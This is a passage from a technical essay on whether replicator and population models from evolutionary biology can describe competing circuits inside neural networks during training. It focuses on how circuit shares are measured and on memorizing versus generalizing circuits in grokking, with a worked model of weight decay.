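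as long as the push is positive. The exponent is below 1 for any number of factors, so growth is always sub-exponential. In the example with starting sizes of 0.002 and 0.001 and three factors, the smaller competitor is at 0.92 when the larger reaches 1, compared with 0.035 under gradient flow. The size of the push has also dropped out of the formula. A circuit that lowers the loss twice as much per unit of strength grows no faster than its rival, so the fitness differences that drive selection under gradient flow disappear.

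Jacobs and colleagues confirmed part of this picture in experiments. When strengths started near zero, where ordinary gradients almost vanish, gradient descent with a small learning rate stayed stuck while Adam escaped. Results from further training of existing image and language models were consistent with the theory. They also found that a network trained with sign descent and the kind of weight decay usually paired with Adam needs more factors to end up with only a few strong components.

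The same change of optimizer has the opposite effect on the mixture of policies. With two policies, sign ascent raises the better one's logit and lowers the other's at a constant speed, so its odds grow exponentially and its share follows the replicator curve that the ordinary gradient distorted. The better policy's growth advantage now depends only on which policy earns more, not on how much more. Applying a population model to a training run therefore requires knowing how the weights combine to form the competitors and which optimizer updates the weights.

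## What counts as a population and a fitness inside a network

The derivations above all started from a predefined list of competitors and a formula for their strengths. A trained network has no such list, only one set of weights, and nothing inside it reproduces. Applying a population equation therefore requires deciding what the competitors are, how to measure their sizes and where their fitness comes from.

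### Selection without reproduction

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals in a population must vary, the variants must survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring must inherit those differences. Boudry and Friederich treat these conditions as a bare minimum in *The Selfish Machine*, which asks whether competing AI systems evolve in a Darwinian way. They rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's distinction between paradigmatic and marginal cases of selection. Paradigmatic cases have accurate copying, plenty of variation, and success that depends on an individual's own characteristics. One kind of marginal case is growth without clear reproduction, as with empires.

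Circuits vary, and some grow faster than others, but they do not reproduce. Their weights carry over almost unchanged from one training step to the next, which is the closest they come to inheritance. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, points out that heritability and fitness can only be discussed if we know which organism is the parent of which. A circuit's only parent is itself one step earlier. However, the replicator equation does not require parents. For example, the shares of money in bank accounts with different interest rates obey it exactly, because each balance grows in proportion to its size.

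Bank accounts don't compete, however, and *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) argues that reproductive competition is a core attribute of populations under selection. Changing shares alone don't establish competition, since the independent modes in a linear network also gain and lose share. A more direct test is to weaken one circuit during training and see whether the other grows faster, as it should if both were reducing the same error.

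Faster growth can also be due to chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes two genotypes of a plant that grow equally well in the same soil. By chance, more seeds of one genotype land on soil containing lead, so the other leaves more offspring through drift rather than selection. Similarly, a circuit might outgrow its rival only because its random initial weights were larger. If it has three or more factors, this head start also gives it a higher growth rate. Retraining from many random starts separates the two explanations, because the same solution keeps winning if it has a real advantage, while the winner varies if the difference is due to chance.

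One could also drop the population. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that a single entity can adapt if its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and variation stays below an "error threshold" beyond which it loses improvements as fast as it gains them. Arthur's example is a lock with 23 letter wheels. Opening it at one random guess per second would take about $10^{25}$ years, but only about ten minutes if correct letters stay in place. In a neural network, the features are the weights, good states last because gradients there are small, and a low learning rate keeps variation below the threshold. This describes training fairly well, although a gradient step computed on all the examples isn't random. But the account treats the whole network as the entity that adapts, so it doesn't give circuits population shares and can't be used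 to predict which of two circuits will win.

### Populations of whole networks

Under certain conditions natural selection is a form of noisy gradient ascent. Suppose a parent with weights $\theta$ has two offspring, an exact copy and a mutant $\theta + m$, and only one survives to become the next parent. Assume also that

- the weights are continuous and fitness is a fixed function $F$ of them,
- mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction,
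- the mutant's chance of surviving rises with its gain in fitness.

For a tiny mutation the gain is $m\cdot\nabla F$. If the mutant survives with probability $\tfrac12 + k\,m\cdot\nabla F$, where $k$ is the strength of selection, then sideways mutations cancel on average and the mean surviving mutation is

$$\mathbb{E}[m \mid \text{mutant survives}] = 2k\sigma^2\,\nabla F,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of mutations in each direction. This is a gradient step with learning rate $2k\sigma^2$. The result extends to large populations if each mutation either spreads to everyone or disappears before the next one arises. It also holds with many mutations in circulation at once, provided that individuals mix their genes thoroughly and never split into species.

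The equivalence covers only the average direction. Shrinking the mutations doesn't remove the noise, because it also slows the climb, so the random wandering over a given distance uphill stays the same. The noise in ordinary training also has a different structure, because it comes from the choice of examples. If each example pushes two weights either both up or both down, they wander together in training, whereas random mutations move them independently. If the fitter offspring always survives, the average step is as long on a gentle slope as on a steep one. The equivalence therefore doesn't justify applying biological results about speed or chance to training.

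Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, gets a closer match by working out what noise must be added. The population is a cloud of weight vectors, and its variance $V_g$ in generation $g$ serves as the learning rate. To leading order, the noise must have variance $\mu^2 I - (V_{g+1} - V_g)$, where $\mu$ is the mutation rate and $I$ the identity matrix, so with a constant learning rate it is equally strong in every direction. With this noise, stochastic gradient descent and several more elaborate methods faithfully simulate an asexual population, though Adam also needs a change to its momentum term. The proof requires that a type's fitness not depend on how common other types are, a condition that two circuits violate when they reduce the same error.

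In both results, the competitors are alternative versions of the entire network, and a training run contains only one of them. A circuit is part of a competitor, much as an organ is part of an organism. Even an exact equivalence would therefore not imply that circuits inside one network follow a replicator equation.

### Price's equation

The geneticist George Price found an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two parts. Let $q_i$ be the share of type $i$, let $z_i$ be its value for some trait, and let primes mark values after the change. In the form given by Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, it is

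$$\Delta \bar z = \sum_i \Delta q_i\, z_i + \sum_i q_i'\,\Delta z_i .$$

The first sum is the effect of changing shares and equals the covariance between relative fitness and the trait. The second is the effect of changes within the types.

Suppose a memorizing circuit has 90% of the influence and gets 10% of new examples right, while a second circuit has the remaining 10% and gets 60% right. Later, the second circuit's share doubles to 20% and its accuracy rises to 90%. The average accuracy, weighted by share, rises from 15% to 26%. Of those 11 points, 5 come from the change in shares and 6 from the second circuit's improvement. A replicator equation with fixed competitors describes only the change in shares, so it would miss more than half of the gain.

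Frank calls the Price equation a notational partition of change. It is true by definition, as is the replicator equation when fitness is defined as observed growth. When the trait is a weight and the population shrinks toward a single point, the regression of fitness on the weight becomes a gradient. Frank uses this to connect the equation to learning algorithms that update one set of weights.

A blogger who writes as tailcalled made the connection more directly in *Price's equation for neural networks* (2022). Let $y$ be any measurable property of a network, such as the probability of a certain action. Under gradient flow, the chain rule gives

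$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \nabla y \cdot \nabla(-L),$$

where the gradients are with respect to the weights and $L$ is the loss. The right-hand side takes the place of the covariance between a trait and fitness, and tailcalled calls it the neural tangent covariance. The post's example is an agent that only rarely approaches juice when it sees it. If the probability $p$ of approaching depends on one weight through the standard S-shaped function, then $dp/dw = p(1-p)$, and the network's sensitivity is the square of that. At $p = 1\%$ the square is about 0.0001. The post had guessed $p(1-p)$, about 0.01, and a later comment corrected it. The square is the same factor that slows rare policies under the ordinary gradient.

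The formula also yields a condition for circuits. Suppose the loss depends on the weights only through the circuits' strengths $a_1,\dots,a_n$, and let $g_j = -\partial L/\partial a_j$ be the push on circuit $j$. Then

$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = \sum_j g_j\,\nabla a_i\cdot\nabla a_j .$$

This has replicator form, with fitness proportional to the push, if $\nabla a_i\cdot\nabla a_j$ is zero for different circuits and $|\nabla a_i|^2$ is proportional to $a_i$. Squared weights and products of two equal weights meet both conditions. In a real network, a researcher with a formula for each circuit's strength could compute these dot products of gradients at any checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training) to test both conditions before fitting any curve.

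### Measuring a circuit's share

The simplest measure of a circuit's size is its weight norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Researchers have used it to follow competing subnetworks during grokking. It needs no test data, but it can change even when the circuit computes the same function. If a neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, changing them to 10 and 0.1 leaves its output the same but raises the sum of squares from 2 to about 100.

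The measured time of a takeover can also depend on whether we track norm or output. Suppose a new circuit produces four times as much output as the old one from the same sum of squared weights. When the new circuit supplies half the output, it has only a fifth of the squared weight. If squared weight grows in proportion to output and the advantage is 0.001 per step, as in the earlier example, the new circuit reaches half the squared weight about 1,390 steps after it reaches half the output.

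A second approach is ablation, which switches off part of a network and measures how much the output suffers. This tests whether the part matters, but the shares it gives need not add up to 100%. If either of two circuits can produce the right answer alone, removing one does not affect the answer, so both appear to have a share of zero. If the answer needs both, each appears to have a share of 100%. Researchers can also switch off a part in several ways, such as by replacing its output with zero, an average or its value on another input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that scores for how well a circuit explains a model's behavior are highly sensitive to such details.

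The rest of the network may also respond when a component is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which removing one attention layer (a layer that moves information between words) made a later one contribute more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which an attention head, one unit of such a layer, adds 0.5 to the score of the right answer, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2 because other components make up 0.3. The head's share is therefore two and a half times as large when measured by direct contribution as when measured by ablation (removing the head).

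Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this compensation comes from opposition already present in the intact model rather than from a reaction to the ablation. In four language models that judged statements true or false, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict, and many later components opposed those neurons in the intact model. Gradually weakening the neurons reduced this opposition proportionally. Straight lines fitted at three strengths predicted the components' contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. The effect of removing a circuit therefore depends on both the circuit itself and how strongly others oppose it, and both may change during training.

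A share measured by ablation can be negative. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) follows three attention heads in one layer of a language model during training. One contributed early, another was prominent at step 3,000, and the third still helped at the end. By step 32,000, removing either of the first two improved performance. The replicator equation doesn't make sense for negative shares, because a circuit at −10% with a growth advantage would become more negative.

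The third kind of measure is the strength of a known feature, such as the Fourier signals that networks use for modular addition. It can detect a circuit long before the circuit affects the output, which makes it useful for forecasting. But researchers must already know which feature to look for, and a network can represent a feature without using it to produce its answer.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for any of these. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares two checkpoints of one network that were both essentially perfect at their task. The smallest group of units that could do the task shrank from four to three between the first checkpoint and the second.

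A reasonable precaution is to use at least two measures of a circuit's share and to state in advance which one the model describes. If the measures disagree on which circuit is growing, the share to be predicted isn't yet well defined.

### Overlapping, composite and newly built circuits

Suppose two circuits share their incoming weight, so that $a_1 = u v_1$ and $a_2 = u v_2$. The general formula gives

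$$\frac{da_1}{dt} = g_1(u^2+v_1^2) + g_2 v_1 v_2 .$$

The last term is growth that circuit 1 gets from the push on circuit 2. If all three weights equal 1 and only circuit 2 is useful, circuit 1 still grows half as fast as circuit 2. Biologists call this hitchhiking when a gene spreads because it sits next to a beneficial one. An observer who treated growth as a measure of fitness would wrongly conclude that circuit 1 was helping to reduce the loss.

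A new circuit can compete with an older one while also depending on part of it. For example, the new circuit might take the output of the old circuit's first stage and process it differently. Ablating that stage disables both circuits, so it counts toward both shares. As the new circuit takes over, the old circuit's direct contribution to the answer shrinks, but its first stage has to remain. A model with a single size for each circuit cannot represent this. It would need a separate size for each stage, with the growth of each depending on the others.

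It can also be unclear whether a circuit is still the same one after its components change. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) examines a task in which a model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. Individual attention heads joined and left the circuit during training, while the overall algorithm stayed much the same. These changes happen within a single competitor if a circuit is defined by its function, but look like a series of competitors replacing one another if it is defined by its heads.

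Even at a single moment, a network can be divided into competing circuits in more than one way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes an exhaustive search of small networks trained on logical functions, which found several error-free circuits in one network and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. The number grew dramatically with network size. This affects forecasts because grouping circuits changes their apparent fitness. Two circuits of equal size with constant fitnesses of 1 and 2 have an average fitness of 1.5, which approaches 2 as the fitter circuit comes to make up most of the pair. A researcher who counted the pair as one circuit would see its fitness rise and might wrongly infer that fitness depends on share.

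Gradients can also build a circuit that wasn't there at the start. For example, a path with one zero weight and one nonzero weight can grow from zero strength. Its growth rate divided by its size is infinite at first, so it has no well-defined initial fitness. Adding a mutation term to the replicator equation lets the path grow from zero, but the term would need its own formula, derived from the loss. This is because the gradient creates new strength where it reduces the loss, while biological mutation occurs regardless of what would be useful.

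Births of this kind may be common early in training. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) tracks features in two language models at seven checkpoints over 143,000 steps, and most of the changes in the set of features occurred in the first 10,000. A model with a fixed list of competitors may be better suited to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing network. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) tested a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, and found that fine-tuned versions of the language model Llama-7B still used it.

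Growth curves help distinguish a circuit that was present from the start of training from one that training built from nothing. An existing circuit that grows in proportion to its size doubles at regular intervals, whereas a new one that gradients build at a steady rate takes longer to double each time. Measurement error can hide the difference, because a circuit too weak to detect looks the same as one that doesn't exist.

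### A network trained with a replicator rule

In *Pruning as Evolution*, Shah and Khan avoid many of these problems by defining the competitors themselves. Their digit-recognition network has two hidden layers, with 512 and 256 neurons. Each neuron's population mass $p_i$, which multiplies its weights, starts at 1. After each ordinary gradient step on the weights, a second step changes the masses:

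$$p_i \leftarrow p_i + \eta_p\,p_i(\phi_i-\bar\phi), \qquad \phi_i = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i}\right| - \lambda p_i .$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the fitness, $\bar\phi$ is its mass-weighted average, $\eta_p = 0.0005$ and $\lambda = 0.001$. A neuron therefore counts as fit if a small change in its mass would change the loss a lot.

This is a questionable measure of usefulness. The absolute value discards the sign, so a neuron whose growth would make the network worse gets the same score as one whose growth would make it better. The sensitivity also falls to zero once gradient descent has settled on the best weights for a neuron, even if the network can't work without it.

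Shah and Khan trained a network for 20 passes through 60,000 images and then removed the neurons with the smallest masses. Their only baseline was the full network, which got 98.08% of test images right.

| Neurons removed | Accuracy, replicator rule | Accuracy, replicator rule with mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 95.51% | 95.48% |
| 40% | 92.89% | 92.61% |
| 45% | 92.17% | 92.35% |
| 50% | 88.25% | 88.57% |

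They also tried a "normalized" rule, which gave exactly the same results as the replicator rule because the two formulas are algebraically identical, so the match is not evidence of robustness. They ran each rule once, from a single random seed, so the small differences between the columns could easily be chance.

No neuron came close to extinction. None had a mass below 0.6, while removing those below 0.7 eliminated 54.8% of the neurons and lowered accuracy to 85.73%. The settings almost guaranteed this, because Shah and Khan limited the selection signal to 0.10, so no mass could fall below about 0.63 over the roughly 9,380 updates. More than a third of the neurons ended within 1% of that minimum. Their order probably carries little information, since the limit determined their masses more than their fitness did. In the run with mutation, raising the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.9 removed more neurons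 yet increased accuracy from 79.42% to 81.40%, which also suggests that the ranking is unreliable.

The results show that a network can learn well while a replicator rule adjusts its parts. They don't establish that the masses identify expendable neurons, because they include no comparison with removing neurons at random or by the size of their weights. To show that ordinary training follows such a rule, a researcher would have to leave the masses out, or let gradient descent set them, and find that independently measured shares still changed as the equation predicts.

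### What a real prediction requires

A population model should predict the later course of training from shares and fitnesses measured early, on runs not used to fit it. A researcher would use one set of runs to choose the competitors, the measure of share and the form of the equation, and then fix all three. The researcher would then apply the model to the early checkpoints of new runs with different random starts, and test whether it predicts which competitor wins, when it wins and what happens to the loser.

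The model's predictions also have to be more accurate than simple guesses. The simple guess for the winner is the circuit with the largest initial share, and for the timing it is the average takeover time in the earlier runs. If every run switches near step 9,000, a model that predicts step 9,200 is no better than that average. Researchers should therefore change something that affects the outcome in the new runs, such as the strength of weight decay or the amount of data, and record the model's forecast beforehand.

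Intervening on the network gives a sharper test. In the earlier example, the newcomer has about 0.5% of the influence at step 4,000 and an advantage of 0.001 per step. If a researcher halves its strength at that point and lets training continue, the replicator equation predicts a takeover about 690 steps later. An S-shaped curve fitted to the number of training steps predicts no delay. If the newcomer instead grows by a fixed amount each step, the delay equals the time it took to build the removed half, which could be as much as 2,000 steps.

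## Memorizing against generalizing circuits in grokking

Grokking is the case with the most evidence of two circuits competing inside one network. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022), using small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The networks had to fill in missing entries in tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols themselves didn't show that 5 comes after 4.

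In the best-known run, a network with about 400,000 weights was trained on half of the division table. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000.

The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. Power and colleagues trained networks on an operation that combines rearrangements of five objects. When the training data covered 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%, while the time needed to fit the training examples hardly changed. Weight decay helped more than any other change to training that they tried, and more than halved the data needed compared with most of the alternatives. However, the run that took a million steps used no weight decay, which is a problem for any explanation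 that relies on it.

### Three phases in modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined a one-layer transformer as it grokked. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113, then worked out the algorithm it had learned. The network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating, so the result wraps around as modular addition requires. It does this at five frequencies, which set how fast the numbers go around the circle. Removing these five frequencies from the output reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

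Two losses measure the circuits separately. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples, computed without the five frequencies, so it shows how well memorization does alone. The restricted loss is computed with only the five frequencies and shows how well the generalizing circuit does alone. An epoch is one pass through the training data, which in this experiment was also one step.

| Epochs | Phase | Measurements |
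|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorization | Training loss and excluded loss fall, restricted loss stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall, the sum of squared weights falls smoothly |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | Loss on new examples suddenly drops, the sum of squared weights falls sharply |

The generalizing circuit therefore grew for about 8,000 epochs while accuracy on new examples stayed low. That accuracy jumped during cleanup, when the network shed the memorizing circuit. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applies the same method to other mathematical operations and reports the same three phases, though they partly overlapped.

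These measurements fit the picture of a rare competitor that grows unnoticed, but they are not a forecast, because Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which five frequencies to track. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI systems, describes this as typical of such measures. Nanda and colleagues also say they had no general way to predict when the jump would happen.

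### A few neurons grow while the rest decay

Merrill and colleagues observed the competition in individual neurons of a network trained on sparse parity, the task of multiplying three hidden digits. At each stage of training, they removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights until the predictions changed. The remaining neurons determined the predictions, and their number fell by orders of magnitude as accuracy on new examples jumped.

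They also tracked the weight norm of every neuron. The neurons that dominated during memorization grew slightly before the jump and then died out, and weight decay drove the norms of most of the others toward zero. The neurons of the winning group were inactive during memorization and then grew very rapidly. After the jump, these few neurons alone could reproduce the whole network's predictions, while the remaining neurons' predictions got worse. The pattern was the same with a tenth of the weight decay and with four hidden digits.

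Merrill and colleagues take this as evidence of competition, and they think the growth of the few neurons probably caused the switch. They did not weaken one group to see whether the other then grew faster, so the evidence is correlational. They also caution that the early solution sometimes does more than memorize. In a transformer that learned addition, accuracy on new examples before grokking matched the fraction of sums the network could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result.

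The delay on this task also seems to depend on the training setup. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained networks on sparse parity 15 times and found no delay in any run. The weight norm in their runs ended up larger than when the network fitted the training examples, whereas in modular addition it ends up smaller.

### Circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues offer an explanation of why the network switches at all, given that the memorizing circuit already answers every training example correctly. It has three ingredients:

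- the task has both a memorizing and a generalizing solution,
- the generalizing circuit is more efficient, meaning that it gives the right answer a higher score for the same weight norm,
- the generalizing circuit is slower to learn.

Raising the scores of the right answers makes the network more confident and lowers the training loss, while weight decay penalizes large weights. A network that has fitted its examples can therefore still reduce both the loss and the weight penalty by shifting weight from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one.

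Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. If we add an example to the training set, a circuit that computes the rule already gets it right and doesn't have to change. A memorizing circuit has to store the example, and it needs more weight to do this while keeping its scores on the other examples as high. Memorizing is probably more efficient with only a handful of examples, but it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. At some critical dataset size the two circuits are equally efficient, and above that size weight decay favors the generalizing one.

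Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, so that these networks could only memorize. To get networks that only generalized, they used large datasets and checked that more than 95% of the output came from the rotation algorithm. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach a given score, but the generalizing networks did not. Results for both kinds varied a lot with the random initialization.

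Varma and colleagues then predicted two behaviors that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. The first is ungrokking, in which a network that has learned the rule should go back to memorizing if it continues training on a dataset below the critical size, because memorizing is then more efficient. They tested this by training networks on the full table and then on subsets of 390 to 1,494 examples. Accuracy on the training examples stayed at 100%. With the smallest subsets, accuracy on the sums left out fell to nearly zero, even though the networks had already seen all of them and the smaller datasets contained nothing new.

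The theory also implied that the strength of weight decay should not affect where this transition happens, because it does not change which circuit is more efficient. The curves for different strengths almost coincided. Networks trained on nine other tasks also ungrokked, and on most of these tasks the transition point again did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

The second behavior is semi-grokking, a late rise to only partial accuracy. The theory allows it near the critical size, if training ends with a mixture of both circuits, but does not require it, because one circuit could also displace the other completely. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six ended with clearly intermediate accuracy on new examples, one of them at 83%. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before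 they generalized fully.

The ungrokking results are strong evidence for competition because Varma and colleagues predicted them from the theory before running the experiment, which could easily have turned out otherwise. But while the theory predicts which circuit wins, it does not predict how many steps the switch takes.

### A model of two circuits with weight decay

A small model shows how efficiency and weight decay could determine the timing. Let circuit $i$ have squared weight norm $a_i$ and contribute $c_i a_i$ to the output, so that $c_i$ is its efficiency. The target output is 1, the remaining error is $r = 1 - \sum_j c_j a_j$, the loss is $\tfrac12 r^2$, and weight decay has strength $\lambda$. If each circuit's output is proportional to the square of a weight, gradient flow gives

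$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = a_i\,(4c_i r - 2\lambda).$$

The same equation holds for any circuit whose output quadruples when all its weights double. If $f$ is the output of such a circuit and $w$ its weights, then $w\cdot\nabla f = 2f$, so the squared norm of the weights changes at the rate $2w\cdot(r\nabla f - \lambda w) = 4rf - 2\lambda|w|^2$. This is the equation above with $f = ca$.

The expression in brackets is the circuit's fitness, so the shares follow a replicator equation whose fitness comes from the loss. The fitness advantage of the generalizing circuit ($G$) over the memorizing circuit ($M$) is $4(c_G - c_M)\,r$, which is proportional to the remaining error.

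Without weight decay, both circuits stop growing once the error reaches zero, and both survive. A network that has memorized its examples would therefore never grok.

With weight decay, some error always remains. A circuit on its own settles where $4cr = 2\lambda$, at an error of $r = \lambda/(2c)$, so a more efficient circuit can maintain itself at a smaller error. When the memorizing circuit dominates and has settled, the error is still large enough for the generalizing circuit to grow. As it grows, it pushes the error below the level that the memorizing circuit needs, and the memorizing circuit shrinks away. Similarly, in ecology, when species live on a single resource, the species that can survive on the least of it excludes the others.

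Take $c_G = 2$, $c_M = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. A memorizing circuit that starts at 0.01 reaches 99% of the target in about 2.5 time units and then holds the error at 0.005. At that error, a small generalizing circuit grows at the rate $4\times2\times0.005 - 0.02 = 0.02$ per time unit. Suppose its squared norm is 0.0001 at this point. The error adjusts much faster than the circuits do, so we can treat it as always in balance. With $p$ as the generalizing circuit's share of the output, this gives

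$$r = \frac{0.005}{1+p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{0.02}{1+p}\;p\,(1-p).$$

| Time after memorization | Generalizing circuit's share of the output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% |
| 100 | 0.15% |
| 200 | 1.1% |
| 300 | 7% |
| 400 | 30% |
| 500 | 62% |
| 600 | 84% |
| 800 | 98% |

The generalizing circuit supplies half of the output after about 460 time units, nearly 200 times as long as memorization took. With a constant advantage of 0.02, it would have taken about 425. It takes longer because its advantage falls to 0.01 as the circuit reduces the error that its growth depends on.

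In general, if $\rho = c_G/c_M$ is the ratio of the efficiencies and $p_0$ is the small share at the end of memorization, the wait is

$$t_{1/2} \approx \frac{\ln\frac{1}{2p_0} + \rho\ln 2}{2\lambda\,(\rho-1)} .$$

Halving the weight decay doubles the wait before the generalizing circuit takes over. The wait depends only logarithmically on that circuit's initial share, as it does when the advantage is constant. It grows without limit as the two circuits' efficiencies approach each other, so a network close to the critical dataset size could remain in its memorizing phase for a very long time.

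However, efficiency and weight decay alone don't produce a delay. In this model the more efficient circuit also grows faster, because $c$ multiplies the push from the loss. If both circuits started at 0.01, the generalizing one would supply about 93% of the output by the time the network had fitted its data, and accuracy on new examples would rise together with training accuracy. While the memorizing circuit grows a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1, a circuit that is twice as efficient grows ten-thousandfold. To be at only 0.0001 when memorization is complete, it must start at about 0.00000001. So for a delay to occur, either the generalizing circuit must start with almost nothing, or something else must slow it down, such as the need to assemble several parts before any of them is useful.

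Varma and colleagues simulated a generalizing circuit that developed more slowly than the memorizing one. They made each circuit's strength a product of two numbers. The first started at zero for both circuits, while the second started at 1 for the memorizing circuit and at 0.005 for the generalizing one. The simulated network grokked. When they gave both circuits the same starting values, the delay in generalization disappeared, and when they made the generalizing circuit less efficient than the memorizing one, it never grew.

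### How well the two-circuit model fits

The two-circuit model is an illustration with invented constants, but it reproduces the long period of invisible growth seen in the experiments. It also reproduces ungrokking, because a smaller dataset makes $c_M$ larger than $c_G$, and any surviving trace of the memorizing circuit then grows back. Weight decay changes how fast the circuits switch in either direction, but not which one wins, which agrees with Varma and colleagues' results.

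The model's timescale is also of the right order. In the worked example, the waiting time multiplied by the decay rate is 4.6. In Nanda and colleagues' run, weights decayed by 0.1% per step and circuit formation lasted 8,000 steps, so the same product is 8. This is weak support, since different values of $c$ and $p_0$ would have given a different number in the worked example.

The assumption of constant efficiency looks wrong. In one grokking run that Varma and colleagues followed in detail, the scores from both circuits rose between steps 200 and 1,500 while the total weight norm fell, so both circuits were becoming more efficient. This may also explain why the winning neurons in Merrill and colleagues' network had ordinary weight norms until shortly before the jump. A neuron can turn toward the three relevant digits without getting larger, which would raise $c$ first and $a$ only afterward.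 The model omits this construction stage and describes only how a finished circuit grows.

The model also seems to understate the effect of data. If the memorizing circuit's efficiency is inversely proportional to the number of examples, and the dataset is twice the critical size, then removing one example in 28 lengthens the wait by about 7%. Power and colleagues saw the wait grow by 40% to 50% when they removed about that share of the examples. The comparison is rough because their task was different. The model's wait also rises more steeply near the critical size, which could narrow the gap. But Varma and colleagues put the critical size for modular addition well below the smallest datasets on which anyone had demonstrated grokking, and they list the steep rise in the wait as datasets shrink among the questions their theory leaves open.

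The model also describes mixtures poorly. Varma and colleagues proved that whether circuits that give the same answers on the training data can coexist depends on a number $\kappa$, defined so that doubling all of a circuit's weights multiplies its output by $2^\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 2 or more, the best solution under ordinary weight decay uses only the most efficient circuit. The two-circuit model is the case $\kappa = 2$. If $\kappa$ is below 2, the best solution uses every circuit to some extent. In their simulation, with $\kappa = 1.2$ and a memorizing circuit that needed twice the norm, the best mixture is 8 to 1 in favor of the generalizing circuit.

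Real networks seem to behave more like the second case. When Varma and colleagues measured both circuits at the end of their ungrokking runs, the ratio between them changed smoothly with dataset size, over six orders of magnitude. Complete exclusion would have produced a sudden switch. The smooth change is surprising because a transformer multiplies several layers of weights together, which should put $\kappa$ above 2. One possible reason is that memorization has parts that can grow and shrink separately. Circuits can also coexist because each does something the other cannot. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes experiments by Doshi and colleagues in which some training answers were wrong, and memorization persisted alongside the general rule until pruning or regularization reduced it.

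Some of the partial mixtures were temporary. One network with 1,532 training examples stayed at about 55% accuracy for ten million epochs and then rose to 100% as its weight norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues speculate that training had found a new and more efficient generalizing circuit. A population model with a fixed list of competitors could not have predicted the appearance of a new circuit.

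The starting point affected the outcome. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with some 2,000 examples, while networks that had already learned the rule kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. In the two-circuit model, a head start affects only the timing, so both groups should reach the same final state given the same amount of data. Perhaps the networks that started from random weights had not finished training, since the others reached a lower training loss. Or the head start may determine which circuit wins, as it can when circuits have three or more factors. Varma and colleagues conclude that the idea of a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification.

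### Grokking without weight decay

Under the two-circuit model, grokking is impossible without weight decay, but networks have grokked without it. One example is Power and colleagues' million-step run. Another is in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, where de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) trained a transformer on modular division with weight decay set to zero. Its training error vanished after about 5,000 steps, but it generalized only at around 100,000. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, saw no grokking on modular addition unless they used weight decay or some other regularization.

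Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself tends to favor efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay. The choice of loss may also matter. The squared error in the two-circuit model can reach zero, but cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, never does, because more confidence in the correct answers always lowers it further. The Adam optimizer then scales up the small gradients that remain. Training could therefore still strengthen the generalizing circuit after memorization, even without weight decay.

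Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyze a model in which the push has a different origin. Every example has one faint "core" feature, of strength $\varepsilon$, that always reveals the correct label, and $d$ "nuisance" features that are pure noise. The network multiplies the core feature by a product of two weights, $uv$, and each nuisance feature by a single weight. The nuisance weights quickly exploit chance correlations to fit the $n$ training examples. The core feature's contribution $\theta = \varepsilon uv$ then grows slowly. If $u$ and $v$ start out equal, it follows

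$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} \approx 2\theta\,\big[\varepsilon q\,(1-\theta) - \lambda\big],$$

where $q$ is the fraction of the labels' variation that the nuisance features cannot fit, roughly $1 - d/n$.

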